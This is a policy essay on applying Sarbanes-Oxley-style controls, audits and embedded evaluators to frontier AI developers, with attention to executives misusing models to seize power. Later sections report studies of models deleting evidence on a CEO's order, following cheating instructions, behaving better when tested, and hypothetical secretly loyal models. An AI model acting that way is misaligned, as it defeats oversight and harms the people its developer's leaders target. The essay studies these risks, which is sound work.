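SolarWinds sells software that businesses and government agencies use to manage their networks. Hackers linked to Russian intelligence slipped malicious code into its updates, and the company disclosed the attack in December 2020. In October 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds and its head of information security, Timothy Brown. Part of the case was an ordinary fraud claim, which alleged that the company had praised its password rules and access controls on its website when staff knew that both were poor.

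The other, more ambitious part relied on the 1977 law's requirement for a system of internal accounting controls that gives reasonable assurance that people can access company assets only with management's authorization. The SEC reasoned that source code and databases were among SolarWinds's most valuable assets, and that weak passwords therefore violated the law. It also used this theory in a settlement with R.R. Donnelley, a printing and marketing company, which paid about $2.1 million in June 2024.

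Judge Paul Engelmayer of the federal court in Manhattan rejected the theory on July 18, 2024. He agreed that cybersecurity was vitally important, but read "accounting" as limiting the whole phrase. The other parts of the provision concern transactions, financial statements and the comparison of recorded assets with real ones, and Congress wrote it in response to false books and secret payments. He concluded that the law covers a company's financial accounting controls, not its cybersecurity in general.

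Engelmayer also dismissed the claim about disclosure controls. SolarWinds had a procedure for rating security incidents and passing the serious ones up to senior managers. Staff had rated two incidents too low, but he held that such mistakes did not by themselves show that the procedure was badly designed. He let the SEC pursue its fraud claims about the website statement, but the SEC dropped them in November 2025 and cannot bring them again. No appeals court reviewed the ruling, and other judges are free to disagree with it.

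A model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, are at least as valuable to an AI developer as source code was to SolarWinds. Under the SEC's theory, the agency could have argued that a developer with loose controls on access to its weights was breaking the law. Under Engelmayer's reading, it could not, unless that access affected the accounts. The ruling also weakens the most promising existing prohibition, the ban in Section 13(b)(5) on knowingly circumventing a company's controls. That ban uses the same term, "internal accounting controls", so an executive who bypassed the approvals for copying a model would probably not violate it. The only claims that survived in court were about what SolarWinds had said.

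This reading seems to fit the law's wording. A broader reading would not have restrained executives anyway, because the 1977 law lets management authorize access.

### AI laws in force

Legislators have begun to regulate the most advanced models directly. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York enacted the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. Amendments then brought it close to California's law, and its duties begin on January 1, 2027. Illinois and Connecticut also passed laws in 2026. In Europe, the AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine those developers since August 2026. A voluntary code of practice sets out how they can comply.

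The most detailed bill in Congress is the House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in its July 22 version. The table compares its main duties with those in laws that states and the European Union have already passed.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code | FRONTIER Act (July text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required controls | A published safety framework that the developer designs and must follow | Much the same | Risk assessment, mitigation and adequate security; the code adds detail on access and insiders | A published framework that the developer must follow and that meets the regulator's minimum requirements |
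| Executive certification | None | None | None | The lead auditor signs the audit report |
| Outside audit | None | None | No yearly audit of controls; the code usually expects outside evaluation of models | Yearly, including internal controls; licensed verifiers also assess the largest developers |
| Overseer | Office of Emergency Services; attorney general | An office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general | European Commission, through its AI Office | An under secretary of commerce; attorney general |
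| Whistleblower protection | For staff who handle the gravest risks, with an anonymous internal channel | None of its own | The EU's general whistleblower law | A confidential channel to the regulator for reports of incidents |
| Penalty that could apply to circumvention | Up to $1 million per violation, paid by the developer | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations | Up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation for each day it continues, paid by the developer |

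California's law covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and comply with it. The framework must address how they secure unreleased model weights against unauthorized changes or transfers "by internal or external parties", which includes theft by employees. It must also explain how they manage risks from their own use of their models.

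The law does not require any particular control. If a developer writes in its framework that two people must approve every copy of a guardrail-free model, an executive who copies one alone puts the company in breach. If the developer commits only to "appropriate access controls", the same act may be lawful. A developer that promises more therefore risks more fines. Its leaders can also rewrite the framework, as long as they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, which resembles the rule on waivers of a code of ethics in Section 406 of Sarbanes-Oxley. A leader who openly weakened a safeguard would have to disclose the change, but one who ignored the framework without changing it would have nothing to publish, and no outside auditor would be checking.

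SB 53 deals most directly with company leaders in its whistleblower rules. A large developer must give certain employees an anonymous way to report dangers, and officers and directors must receive the reports at least every quarter. If an employee accuses an officer or director of wrongdoing, the developer does not have to share the report with that person. But these protections cover only employees whose work is to assess, manage or respond to the risk of serious safety incidents. An administrator whom a chief executive orders to change the list of approvers may not be covered, and would then have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

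The European code of practice is the most technically detailed. Developers who sign it agree to protect their models against insiders as well as outside attackers. They also agree to limit which people and programs can reach a model's weights, monitor access to the devices that store them, and review permissions regularly. Much of this is logging, and an assessor could test it. But the code lets the developer decide who needs access, and it doesn't require a second approval from outside the chief executive's chain of command. The AI Act governs models that companies place on the European market, so it is less clear how far it applies to a version that never leaves the developer's own servers.

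### What the FRONTIER Act would add

The FRONTIER Act would bring AI law closer to Sarbanes-Oxley. Its main duties would apply to developers that had revenue above $50 million and had spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. Like California's law, it would require them to publish a framework that covers security for unreleased model weights and internal governance to ensure staff follow the framework.

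The main addition is an annual outside audit. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with its framework, and describe any material deviation and the reasons for it. The auditor must also give a "detailed assessment" of the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have real authority. A good auditor could use that wording to ask whether the head of safeguards can refuse the chief executive. The developer must provide timely access to the people, records and systems the auditor reasonably needs, and may not make payment depend on the result. It must publish a summary and an edited copy of the report within 30 days.

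Developers with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years would also need a licensed verifier. Anthropic's revenue passed $5 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The verifier would report to the government at least every six months, cover the developer's internal use of its models, and identify any "failure, deficiency, or material weakness". The drafters took the term "material weakness" from financial auditing, but the verifier would apply a different standard, which is whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A financial auditor never has to weigh a weak control against the company's usefulness.

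The bill would also produce earlier warnings than California's law. SB 53 treats unauthorized access to a model's weights as a reportable incident only if someone dies or is injured. The FRONTIER Act would require the developer to report unauthorized access within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened, even if nobody had used the weights.

A copy that the chief executive took might not. The bill does not define "unauthorized", and at most companies the chief executive can authorize things. The definition of catastrophic risk causes a larger problem, because the framework exists to manage that risk. It covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, and only if the model did one of three kinds of thing:

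- helped with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon
- carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

California's definition is nearly identical. If a developer's chief executive used its model to plan a seizure of power, manipulate directors or spy on rivals, this would probably fall outside the definition unless he asked for help with a weapon. He would be supervising the model closely, and it would be following his instructions. Lawful activity of the federal government would also fall outside the definition, though Davidson and colleagues counted heads of state among the people most likely to attempt an AI-enabled coup.

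The provisions on frameworks and audits do not mention multi-party authorization, logging or misuse by a developer's leaders. Under the July text, the regulator must set minimum requirements for frameworks, and it could fill part of this gap by requiring two approvals for access to weights. The regulator may raise the thresholds for coverage but may not lower them, and it must aim to keep every developer that poses a catastrophic risk covered. That requirement is a better protection against lobbying than any in Section 404(b).

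The company pays the fines, which could reach $365 million for a single violation that continued for a year. The maximum daily fine for one violation would be about half a percent of what Anthropic took in per day in the third quarter of 2026, which was about $184 million. An executive who wanted a model for his own purposes would not pay the fine himself. The bill separately bans knowingly false statements in the reports that accompany a model's release, but not in the summaries of internal risk that developers must send the regulator every three months, where a dishonest leader would have more to hide. Lying to a federal agency is already a crime, which narrows the gap, but Sarbanes-Oxley went beyond the general law by requiring named executives to sign certifications of their companies' financial reports.

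### The other federal bills

None of the federal proposals had become law by early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares three of them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. One of them, Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, sets no binding federal safety standards, which makes it less likely that a regulator could use it to require two approvals.

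Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This is much stricter than anything in Sarbanes-Oxley, which lets companies publish their accounts without asking permission. But the Act would require approval only for release, so an executive could misuse a model inside the company without needing approval.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, has two provisions that bear on company leaders. The first would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people. That would push companies to prevent accidents, but a model that carries out its chief executive's instructions is doing what he intended. The second would place government evaluators inside AI companies. An evaluator who worked in the building, could read the access log and did not depend on the chief executive for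 a salary would be harder to avoid than an annual auditor. Whether that evaluator could stop misuse in progress would depend on what the final text let him see and whom he could call. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only 18 months after Congress passed it.

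## Who could attest to AI safeguards, and who should pay them?

The FRONTIER Act's annual audit and the SAFE AI Act's resident evaluator would both depend on people who can judge whether a developer's safeguards work and are independent enough to report when they don't. In Sarbanes-Oxley, Congress could give the equivalent job to an established accounting profession. Nobody has that standing in AI yet, although several organizations want the role and a few already work inside the leading developers.

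### What an auditor needs

Investors can rely on an auditor's opinion partly because auditors are professionally trained, follow accepted standards and have access to the company's records, and because an overseer may check their work. Only parts of this system exist for frontier AI, meaning the most capable models and the companies that build them.

| What attestation relies on | Public companies' accounts | Frontier AI safeguards |
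|---|---|---|
| Accepted standards | Accounting rules, COSO's framework for controls and the PCAOB's auditing standards | Developers' own policies, a European code of practice and general security standards |
| A trained profession | Licensed accountants, with exams and supervised experience | A few research groups and consulting firms, with no required qualification |
| Access to records | Auditors can withhold their opinion, and executives break the law if they mislead them | Whatever each developer agrees to |
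| An overseer | The PCAOB, which inspects audit firms and can bar them | None |

The lack of standards may be the hardest gap to fill. Writing in a personal capacity, Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that talk of "auditing" is premature. Developers don't make standardized claims about risk that an outsider could confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control. An accountant would have a similar problem if nobody had agreed on what counts as revenue.

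Cotra's objection applies much more to model behavior than to approvals and logs. An assessor doesn't need a mature science of AI risk to find out whether one person can copy a model. Financial auditors already test who can change a payroll file, and some AI developers have obtained SOC 2 reports, in which accountants examine a company's security controls. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) found little evidence that outside checks of this kind extend to how developers govern themselves or whether they follow their own safety policies. A law could fairly soon require attestation of multi-party authorization and logging, and add opinions on refusal safeguards as tests of those safeguards improve.

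### Four levels of assurance

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, now runs AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI developers. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues want auditors to check a developer's claims about safety and security, and to judge its practices against its own policies, the law and the best practice in the industry. If auditors checked only the claims, a developer could pass easily by claiming almost nothing.

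The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behavior by models, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. Auditors would examine the whole company, including its computing hardware, its decision-making, and models it uses only internally. This scope would include a chief executive's private use of a model, but a mandate should explicitly require auditors to check for it, since people who worry about misuse usually think of outsiders.

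Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much the auditor must take on trust. At level 1, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At level 2, they see more confidential material, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the company. At level 4, the highest, they could rule out any significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 soon for the most advanced developers. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

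An audit aimed at a developer's leaders seems to need level 4, because those leaders control much of the evidence. But financial audits don't reach that level either, since forged documents and collusion can defeat them. A legislature could require very strong evidence on a few narrow questions, such as whether anyone acting alone can obtain a model without guardrails, and accept weaker evidence on everything else.

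Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have much deeper access than most evaluators have had. It would cover the internal workings of models, training processes, records of how the company allocates computing power, governance records and interviews with staff. To protect trade secrets, a few auditors could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises, or an AI system could summarize it for them.

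Auditors would also state the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would expire if a new model or a changed setting made those assumptions false. Slow-changing matters such as governance would be reviewed periodically, and faster-changing ones would be monitored by software. A financial audit opinion, by contrast, stays on file unchanged even if the company later replaces its accounting system.

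Under the proposal, the company's board and executives would receive the full report, and the public would get an edited one. That is sensible for most risks, but if the auditor finds that the chief executive has bypassed an approval, the independent directors and the regulator should hear about it before the chief executive does.

Brundage and colleagues also want a nonprofit overseer, modeled on the PCAOB, that would set standards subject to government approval and could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Until a law requires audits, they hope that customers and insurers will demand them. But customers mostly want to know that the product works, so they have less reason to pay for a check on whether the developer's chief executive can copy it. Several co-authors work for organizations that evaluate or insure AI and could gain from demand for audits. AVERI's funders include an AI insurance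 company and non-executive employees of frontier developers, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026).

### Internal auditors who answer to the board

A developer could also employ its own auditors. In 2023, Jonas Schuett, an AI governance researcher, argued that frontier developers need an internal audit team that reports directly to the board. Schuett also expected that the work would slow releases and require rare technical skills, and that the auditors might struggle to stay independent in a company that its founders still run.

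Gomez and colleagues turned the proposal into a set of design choices. They divide the work into three levels: models, the systems around them, and governance. Audits of model-level safeguards, such as refusals, cost the most and go out of date fastest, because users keep finding new ways to make models comply. System-level safeguards, such as access controls and logs, change more slowly, and auditors with ordinary computer-security skills can do much of the testing. Governance questions, such as who can override a safety decision, are the cheapest to audit, and the findings stay current longest. This is encouraging for a mandate aimed at leaders, because most of what it needs falls in the two cheaper categories.

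The team could consist entirely of employees, or the company could hire an outside firm to do everything. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in a mixture, with an internal chief auditor who brings in specialists and gives each only the information they need. Outsiders are less dependent on management, but every extra person who can see the security arrangements could leak them. To limit that risk, access could expire after a set time, or auditors could work in a sealed environment from which they cannot remove data.

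Annual reviews would often be too slow, because developers release major models roughly every 110 days. An internal team can review the access log continuously and investigate a strange entry the same day. Internal auditors exposed WorldCom's fraud, but they depended on the company for their jobs. A developer's internal auditors could therefore supply evidence to an outside assessor but shouldn't replace one.

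### A regulator run by the industry

Another model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit that writes rules for American brokerage firms, examines them, and can fine them. Firms that deal with the public generally have to join and pay its fees. The SEC must approve most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. People from outside the industry hold most of the seats on its board.

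The PCAOB inspects auditors, while FINRA sends its own examiners into brokerage firms. An AI version of FINRA would employ the assessors and send them to each developer, and developers could not choose or dismiss them. It could pay more than the civil service, which would help it hire people who can earn a great deal at the developers. It could also revise technical rules faster than Congress could, though the government agency supervising it would still have to approve them.

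The main difficulty is the small number of AI developers. FINRA has thousands of members, so losing one has little effect on it. If five developers paid for the AI body, each would supply a large share of its budget and have a strong claim to influence its rules. Each would also worry about rivals learning its secrets through the body. To make up for this, the government would have to supervise the body more strictly than it does FINRA.

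FINRA's record also gives some reason for caution. FINRA and its predecessor examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without exposing his fraud, partly because he ran it through an investment advisory business outside their authority. An AI body with authority over only released products would likewise be unable to examine models that executives use internally. The AI body's power to punish might also be limited. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court concluded that a private body probably cannot exercise that much government power unsupervised.

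### The company that pays the auditor

In 2000, Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. Sarbanes-Oxley restricted this kind of arrangement but did not end it. Section 201 bars auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and Section 203 requires the partner in charge of an audit to step aside after five years. Section 206 bars a firm from auditing a company if one of the company's top executives worked on the company's audit as a member of that firm within the past year. The audit committee now hires the auditor, but the company still pays, and it can choose a different firm for the next audit.

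Section 109 funds the PCAOB, which oversees auditors, through a levy on public companies, so no company can punish its inspectors by withholding a fee. Auditors lack this protection. Dyck and colleagues found that auditors who exposed a fraud often lost the client, and Rice and Weber linked higher pay for non-audit work to fewer reported weaknesses.

Most plans for AI would repeat the arrangement. The government would set safety goals and license independent verification organizations, private bodies that would compete to check whether developers meet those goals. The Institute for Law and AI, a think tank, objects in AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that developers would typically select and pay their own verifiers, giving the verifiers a financial reason to be lenient. Competition could make this worse, because a developer that dislikes one verifier's standards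 could switch to another.

Developers have more reason to want a lenient auditor if certification protects them from lawsuits. California's SB 813, which failed this session, would have let developers earn such protection through certification. Connecticut has created a pilot scheme with up to five verifiers, whose approval would help a developer in court without fully protecting it. The FRONTIER Act bars developers from making an auditor's payment depend on the result, but an auditor may still be lenient in order to be hired again.

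### Insurance instead of auditors

The institute would require developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that overlooks a weak safeguard may later have to pay for the damage, whereas a lenient verifier mainly risks its reputation. The insurer would therefore have reason to inspect the safeguards, charge more if they were poor, and refuse to cover the worst developers. In a separate post, the Institute for Law and AI compares this with fire insurance. Homeowners spend too little on fireproofing because part of the benefit goes to their neighbors, but an insurer that covers the whole neighborhood gets the full benefit.

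One objection to mandatory insurance is that insurers do not yet know enough. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes insurers who cannot see which models their customers run or whether the customers' claimed controls exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers had no good way to verify their customers' security. The CSIS paper is mainly about businesses that use AI, and an insurer could demand much more access from the few companies that build it. Mandatory insurance would change who hires the assessors, but insurers would still need skilled people to do the inspecting.

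Insurance also works poorly for the largest harms, because every policy has a limit. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a missing safeguard leads to $1 trillion of damage, and the policy pays at most $10 billion:

expected harm to society = 0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion

expected cost to the insurer = 0.001 × $10 billion = $10 million

The insurer would have little financial reason to spend more than $10 million on preventing an expected loss a hundred times larger. It could have even less reason to prevent misuse by a chief executive, because liability policies usually exclude harm that the insured causes deliberately, so the insurer might owe nothing. If the chief executive used the model to take power, the victims might not find a court willing to hear their claim. A legislature could ban the exclusion for this kind of insurance, but insurance seems better suited to guarding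 against accidents and outside attackers than against a developer's own leaders.

### Changing who chooses and who pays

Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* defends licensed verifiers because the company that builds a system, the body that tests it and the government that sets the standard would all be separate. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes this model, is right that the government could revoke a bad verifier's license, but Andersen's accountants had licenses too. The threat of losing a license only works if somebody inspects the verifiers' work. Even inspection doesn't guarantee good work, since PCAOB inspectors found serious gaps in audits long after inspections began.

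Requiring developers to change assessors periodically would give assessors less reason to keep a client happy. The European Union generally requires large listed companies to change audit firms after ten years, although countries can allow longer, while the United States requires only a change of audit partner. Rice and Weber found that companies reported more weaknesses after changing auditors, which gives some support to rotation. But a new assessor would need months to understand a developer's systems, and very few organizations could take over now.

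A regulator could also assign the assessor. The best evidence for this comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had hired and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. In a two-year experiment with the state's environmental regulator, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*) changed this system for a randomly chosen group of plants. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other staff repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

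Under the old system, auditors had systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. Auditors under the new system were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and the plants reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much random assignment or central payment contributed alone. It is also easier to remeasure smoke than to repeat a judgment about a company's governance. The Gujarat method would therefore best suit tests of approval software, which a second assessor could easily repeat.

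Public funding would remove the developer's control of the money, but taxpayers don't need to bear the cost. Congress could pay the assessors from a levy on developers, much as it funds the PCAOB through a levy. Combining a levy with random assignment among licensed assessors seems better than any of these measures alone. Random assignment would also make it harder for a government to send a friendly assessor to a favored company. But it would achieve little while only two or three organizations were qualified, so the government might first have to pay to train more assessors.

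### What outsiders can see now

Developers have brought in evaluators without a law requiring it. In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, promised to give outside teams the same kind of access as company employees. These pledges are a response to a weakness that Gadinis (2026), in *Berkeley Law professor*, a commentary on Anthropic's share offering, thinks Anthropic has yet to overcome.

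Stavros Gadinis argues that a company regulating itself must choose rules, apply them openly, and monitor and report its own failures. He thinks Anthropic writes and applies rules well but remains vulnerable to monitoring failures. In scandals from the insurer Equity Funding in 1973 to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2022, insiders knew of the problem well before outsiders did, and companies often suppress failures. Anthropic warns that its monitoring doesn't cover every deployment of its models. Its directors may be well protected from shareholders, but they can't act on a failure unless someone reports it to them.

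Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Accenture will test Anthropic's newest models and safeguards, and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly. It acknowledges that the money should come from a common pool or the government, but says neither source exists yet. Accenture would have good reason to avoid a public dispute with Anthropic because so much of its other business is tied to the company.

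METR, by contrast, takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, though it uses large amounts of free access to the companies' models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment in early 2026 of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All four gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced closer access in October, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR staff had company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices.

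OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on November 16. One of them, METR, will study the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. Another, Apollo Research, tests whether models deceive their developers and will have six people at OpenAI for four months. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the terms at length in a post. The table compares the agreements with Anthropic's arrangements.

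| Evaluator | What it can see | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| Accenture at Anthropic | The newest models and their safeguards; no common standard defines the rest | No common standard defines what it must report |
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools, unpublished data, a private risk report and interviews with staff | Its conclusions, but Anthropic may redact any non-public information |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected unreleased models, versions saved during training, monitoring systems, relevant data and researchers | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable |

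Access during development matters because tests of a finished model come too late for many risks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught recent incidents that began much earlier. Models can also detect tests and behave better than usual during them, which is why Apollo Research (2026) had already called in May for access to models' internal workings.

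METR's first results from inside Anthropic show the value and limits of this access. Its team, equal to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks on the main assessment and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But it thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, and it published that view on November 5, while the company was preparing its share offering.

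Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that the details could help other developers move faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) could disclose this because METR had negotiated the right to report redactions and say whether its findings depended on them. Readers therefore know that they can't check much of the reasoning. Andersen never told WorldCom's audit committee that managers were denying Andersen access to the ledger, so METR's terms are an improvement in that respect.

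Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI's terms fall short of Altman's promise, because evaluators get selected materials rather than an employee's general access. Apollo also may not publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This condition would particularly hinder a case against an executive. If an administrator told Apollo that the chief executive had ordered him to switch off a log, OpenAI could decline to confirm it. Apollo could then report that OpenAI had declined, but could not publish the accusation without other evidence.

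The published plans for Apollo and METR at OpenAI cover how models behave, including whether monitors would catch that behavior. They don't include a test of whether an executive acting alone could copy a model. Accenture's work on safeguards could include such a test if Anthropic and Accenture chose to add it.

Some critics doubt that evaluators working on these terms can restrain a developer. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, notes that some METR staff have close friends at AI companies and that METR shares a research center with some of the companies' employees. An accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit. METR's public doubts about the threshold suggest that these ties haven't silenced it. Gyges's other main objection, that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it, is harder to answer.

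Refusing the developer's money doesn't make an evaluator fully independent, because the evaluator may still need the developer's permission to enter the building. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that the evaluations may achieve little if developers ignore the findings. A law could give assessors a right to the access logs, let them speak to staff in private, and require them to report serious problems to the independent directors and the regulator. It could also make it an offense to mislead assessors, as Section 303 does for financial auditors, and bar the developer from ending the audit early.

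## Would such a mandate restrain an executive who wants power?

Even an assessor with those rights might face an opponent whom financial auditors rarely meet. A finance chief who falsifies accounts usually wants money, or time to recover from bad results, and expects the courts to carry on as before. The leader of an AI developer might want enough power to escape the courts. The AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* gives its team's guesses, from 2 to 20 percent, of the chance that a chief executive will use AI to become a dictator, assuming that AI itself does not take over. In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, the lead author of the report on such coups, guessed a chance of about 10 percent that company or government leaders will carry one out in the United States, but called the number "very made up". Nobody has data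 on this, but even the lowest guess is high enough to make it worth asking whether a law modeled on Sarbanes-Oxley would help.

### A penalty that success would cancel

A penalty deters someone only if he expects others to be able to impose it. An executive who took control of a government would choose the prosecutors, so he would have to fear punishment only if he failed. Let *q* be the chance that prosecutors catch and convict a wrongdoer while the courts still work, *F* the cost of the punishment to him, and *s* his chance of taking power. Then:

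expected penalty for accounting fraud = *q* × *F*

expected penalty for trying to seize power = (1 − *s*) × *q* × *F*

If *q* is 50 percent and *s* is 80 percent (both made-up values), the expected penalty is half of *F* for the fraud but only a tenth of *F* for the seizure of power. Deterrence depends on the executive's own estimate of *s*, and an overconfident executive will overestimate it.

The formula also suggests that safeguards can strengthen deterrence without longer prison terms. If they cut the executive's chance of success from 80 to 20 percent, the expected penalty quadruples to 40 percent of *F*. Long sentences alone would least deter the executive whose plan is most likely to succeed.

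The argument is also weaker for the early steps. A chief executive who has just copied a model without approval has not yet seized power, so prosecutors can still charge him, though at present they might struggle to find a charge. In *AI Integrity*, a study of how insiders and foreign states could tamper with AI systems, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) found no case testing whether the main US computer-crime law covers employees who subvert a model through their legitimate access. A mandate that made it an offense to bypass a safeguard would give prosecutors a clear charge, and they would not have to prove what he planned to do next.

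### An act that takes weeks

An annual audit can catch a slow fraud because the fraud is still going on when the auditors arrive. Misuse of AI could be over much sooner. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the head of a fictional developer starts to consider in July 2027 whether to make its models secretly loyal to him, and he gives the order in August. The government sets up an oversight committee later that year and takes away his special access, but by then the models already serve him. Davidson and colleagues calculate that an AI system that thinks ten times as fast as a person, and never rests, could do 30 days' thinking in a day. At that rate it would have the equivalent of 30 years to plan between annual audits.

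The fictional scenario assumes very fast progress and one developer far ahead of the rest, but even so, its chief executive does not dominate the government until after the 2028 election. Davidson told AXRP that a company's general-purpose model would probably not control a country's weapons directly. That would require many specialized systems, and military reviewers might notice flaws in them. Months or years could therefore pass between the breach at the developer and the worst of the harm. Investigators could use that time only if somebody told them about the breach. A later audit might miss it because more capable models could be better at passing tests.

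An annual audit would therefore be useful mainly for checking in advance that the approval software and the same-day alerts to directors work, because those two controls would have to stop the executive.

### Harm that nobody can restate

Sarbanes-Oxley can tolerate some failures. A company whose controls fail can restate its accounts, replace its managers and do better the next year, although this does not repay investors who lost money. Davidson and colleagues fear that the leaders of a successful coup could replace all their human supporters, even their closest allies, with loyal AI systems and stay in power indefinitely. Nobody would then be able to learn from the failure and improve the controls. A control with a 1 percent chance of failing each year might be good enough for accounts, but the chance of at least one failure in 20 years is:

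1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18, or 18 percent

Much of the misuse that a mandate would cover falls well short of this. If a chief executive used a model to spy on the directors, they could dismiss him and cut off his access. Davidson and colleagues themselves think a power-seeker would most plausibly start out wanting much more moderate power.

A secret loyalty may also be reversible for a while. Davidson pointed out that a company could not be sure one would stay hidden, because a better test might be invented years later and run on a stored copy of the model. A plotter would therefore want to destroy the stored copies. A mandate could require the developer to deposit each major model and its training records with a custodian whom the executives do not control, much as Sarbanes-Oxley requires auditors to keep their working papers. The custodian would need excellent security because the deposit would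 be worth stealing.

### A workforce that does not refuse

Controls over executives have depended on employees who could refuse an order, report it or testify about it later. If AI systems do the work, an executive may not need those employees. In a scenario by the AI Futures Project, an AI company's chief executive is uncomfortable asking his engineers for something so close to treason, but he doesn't have to ask them because AI already does most of the company's research. However, automation weakens these controls only if AI systems obey improper orders more readily than people do.

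There is some evidence that AI models follow dishonest instructions more often than people do. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had people write instructions for a task in which misreporting die rolls earned more money, then gave the instructions to other people and to four language models. In this experiment and a similar one about tax, people carried out roughly 25 to 40 percent of the instructions to cheat as much as possible, even though refusing cost them money. The models carried out roughly 60 to 95 percent. Adding an explicit ban to the end of the user's instructions reduced cheating the most, but an executive in charge of the software could leave it out. The sums were tiny, and the models are now old.

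*I must delete the evidence* (Rivasseau, 2026) tested a situation closer to an executive's order. In a simulation run in January 2026, 16 models monitored staff messages at a fictional company, with instructions to obey its chief executive and protect its profits. An employee found evidence of fraud, the chief executive injured him, and the model then received an order to delete his messages. The models deleted evidence in 105 of 160 runs, but four of the 16 models never did. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 complied all ten times, while its later GPT-5.2 refused all ten times and tried to get help. But Google's Gemini 3 Pro, also a newer model, complied nine times out of ten.

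It was only one scenario, but the differences between models suggest that obedience depends heavily on how a developer trains them. A well-trained model could object more reliably than a frightened employee, and every copy would refuse, but the developer's leaders decide how to train it.

Training a model to refuse is also harder when the request is less obviously criminal. In *PowerBench*, 24 models refused an average of 24 percent of requests to gain power at someone else's expense. The rate rose from 14 percent when one individual would lose power to 41 percent when a whole society would. Some of these requests are legitimate, such as seeking a promotion that displaces a superior, so an ideal model would not refuse them all. If anything, the models refused slightly more often when the user was already dominant, which is mildly encouraging for a control on chief executives.

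Automation also leaves fewer people to object. If each participant in a scheme had an independent 10 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one would do so is:

with 20 participants: 1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88, or 88 percent

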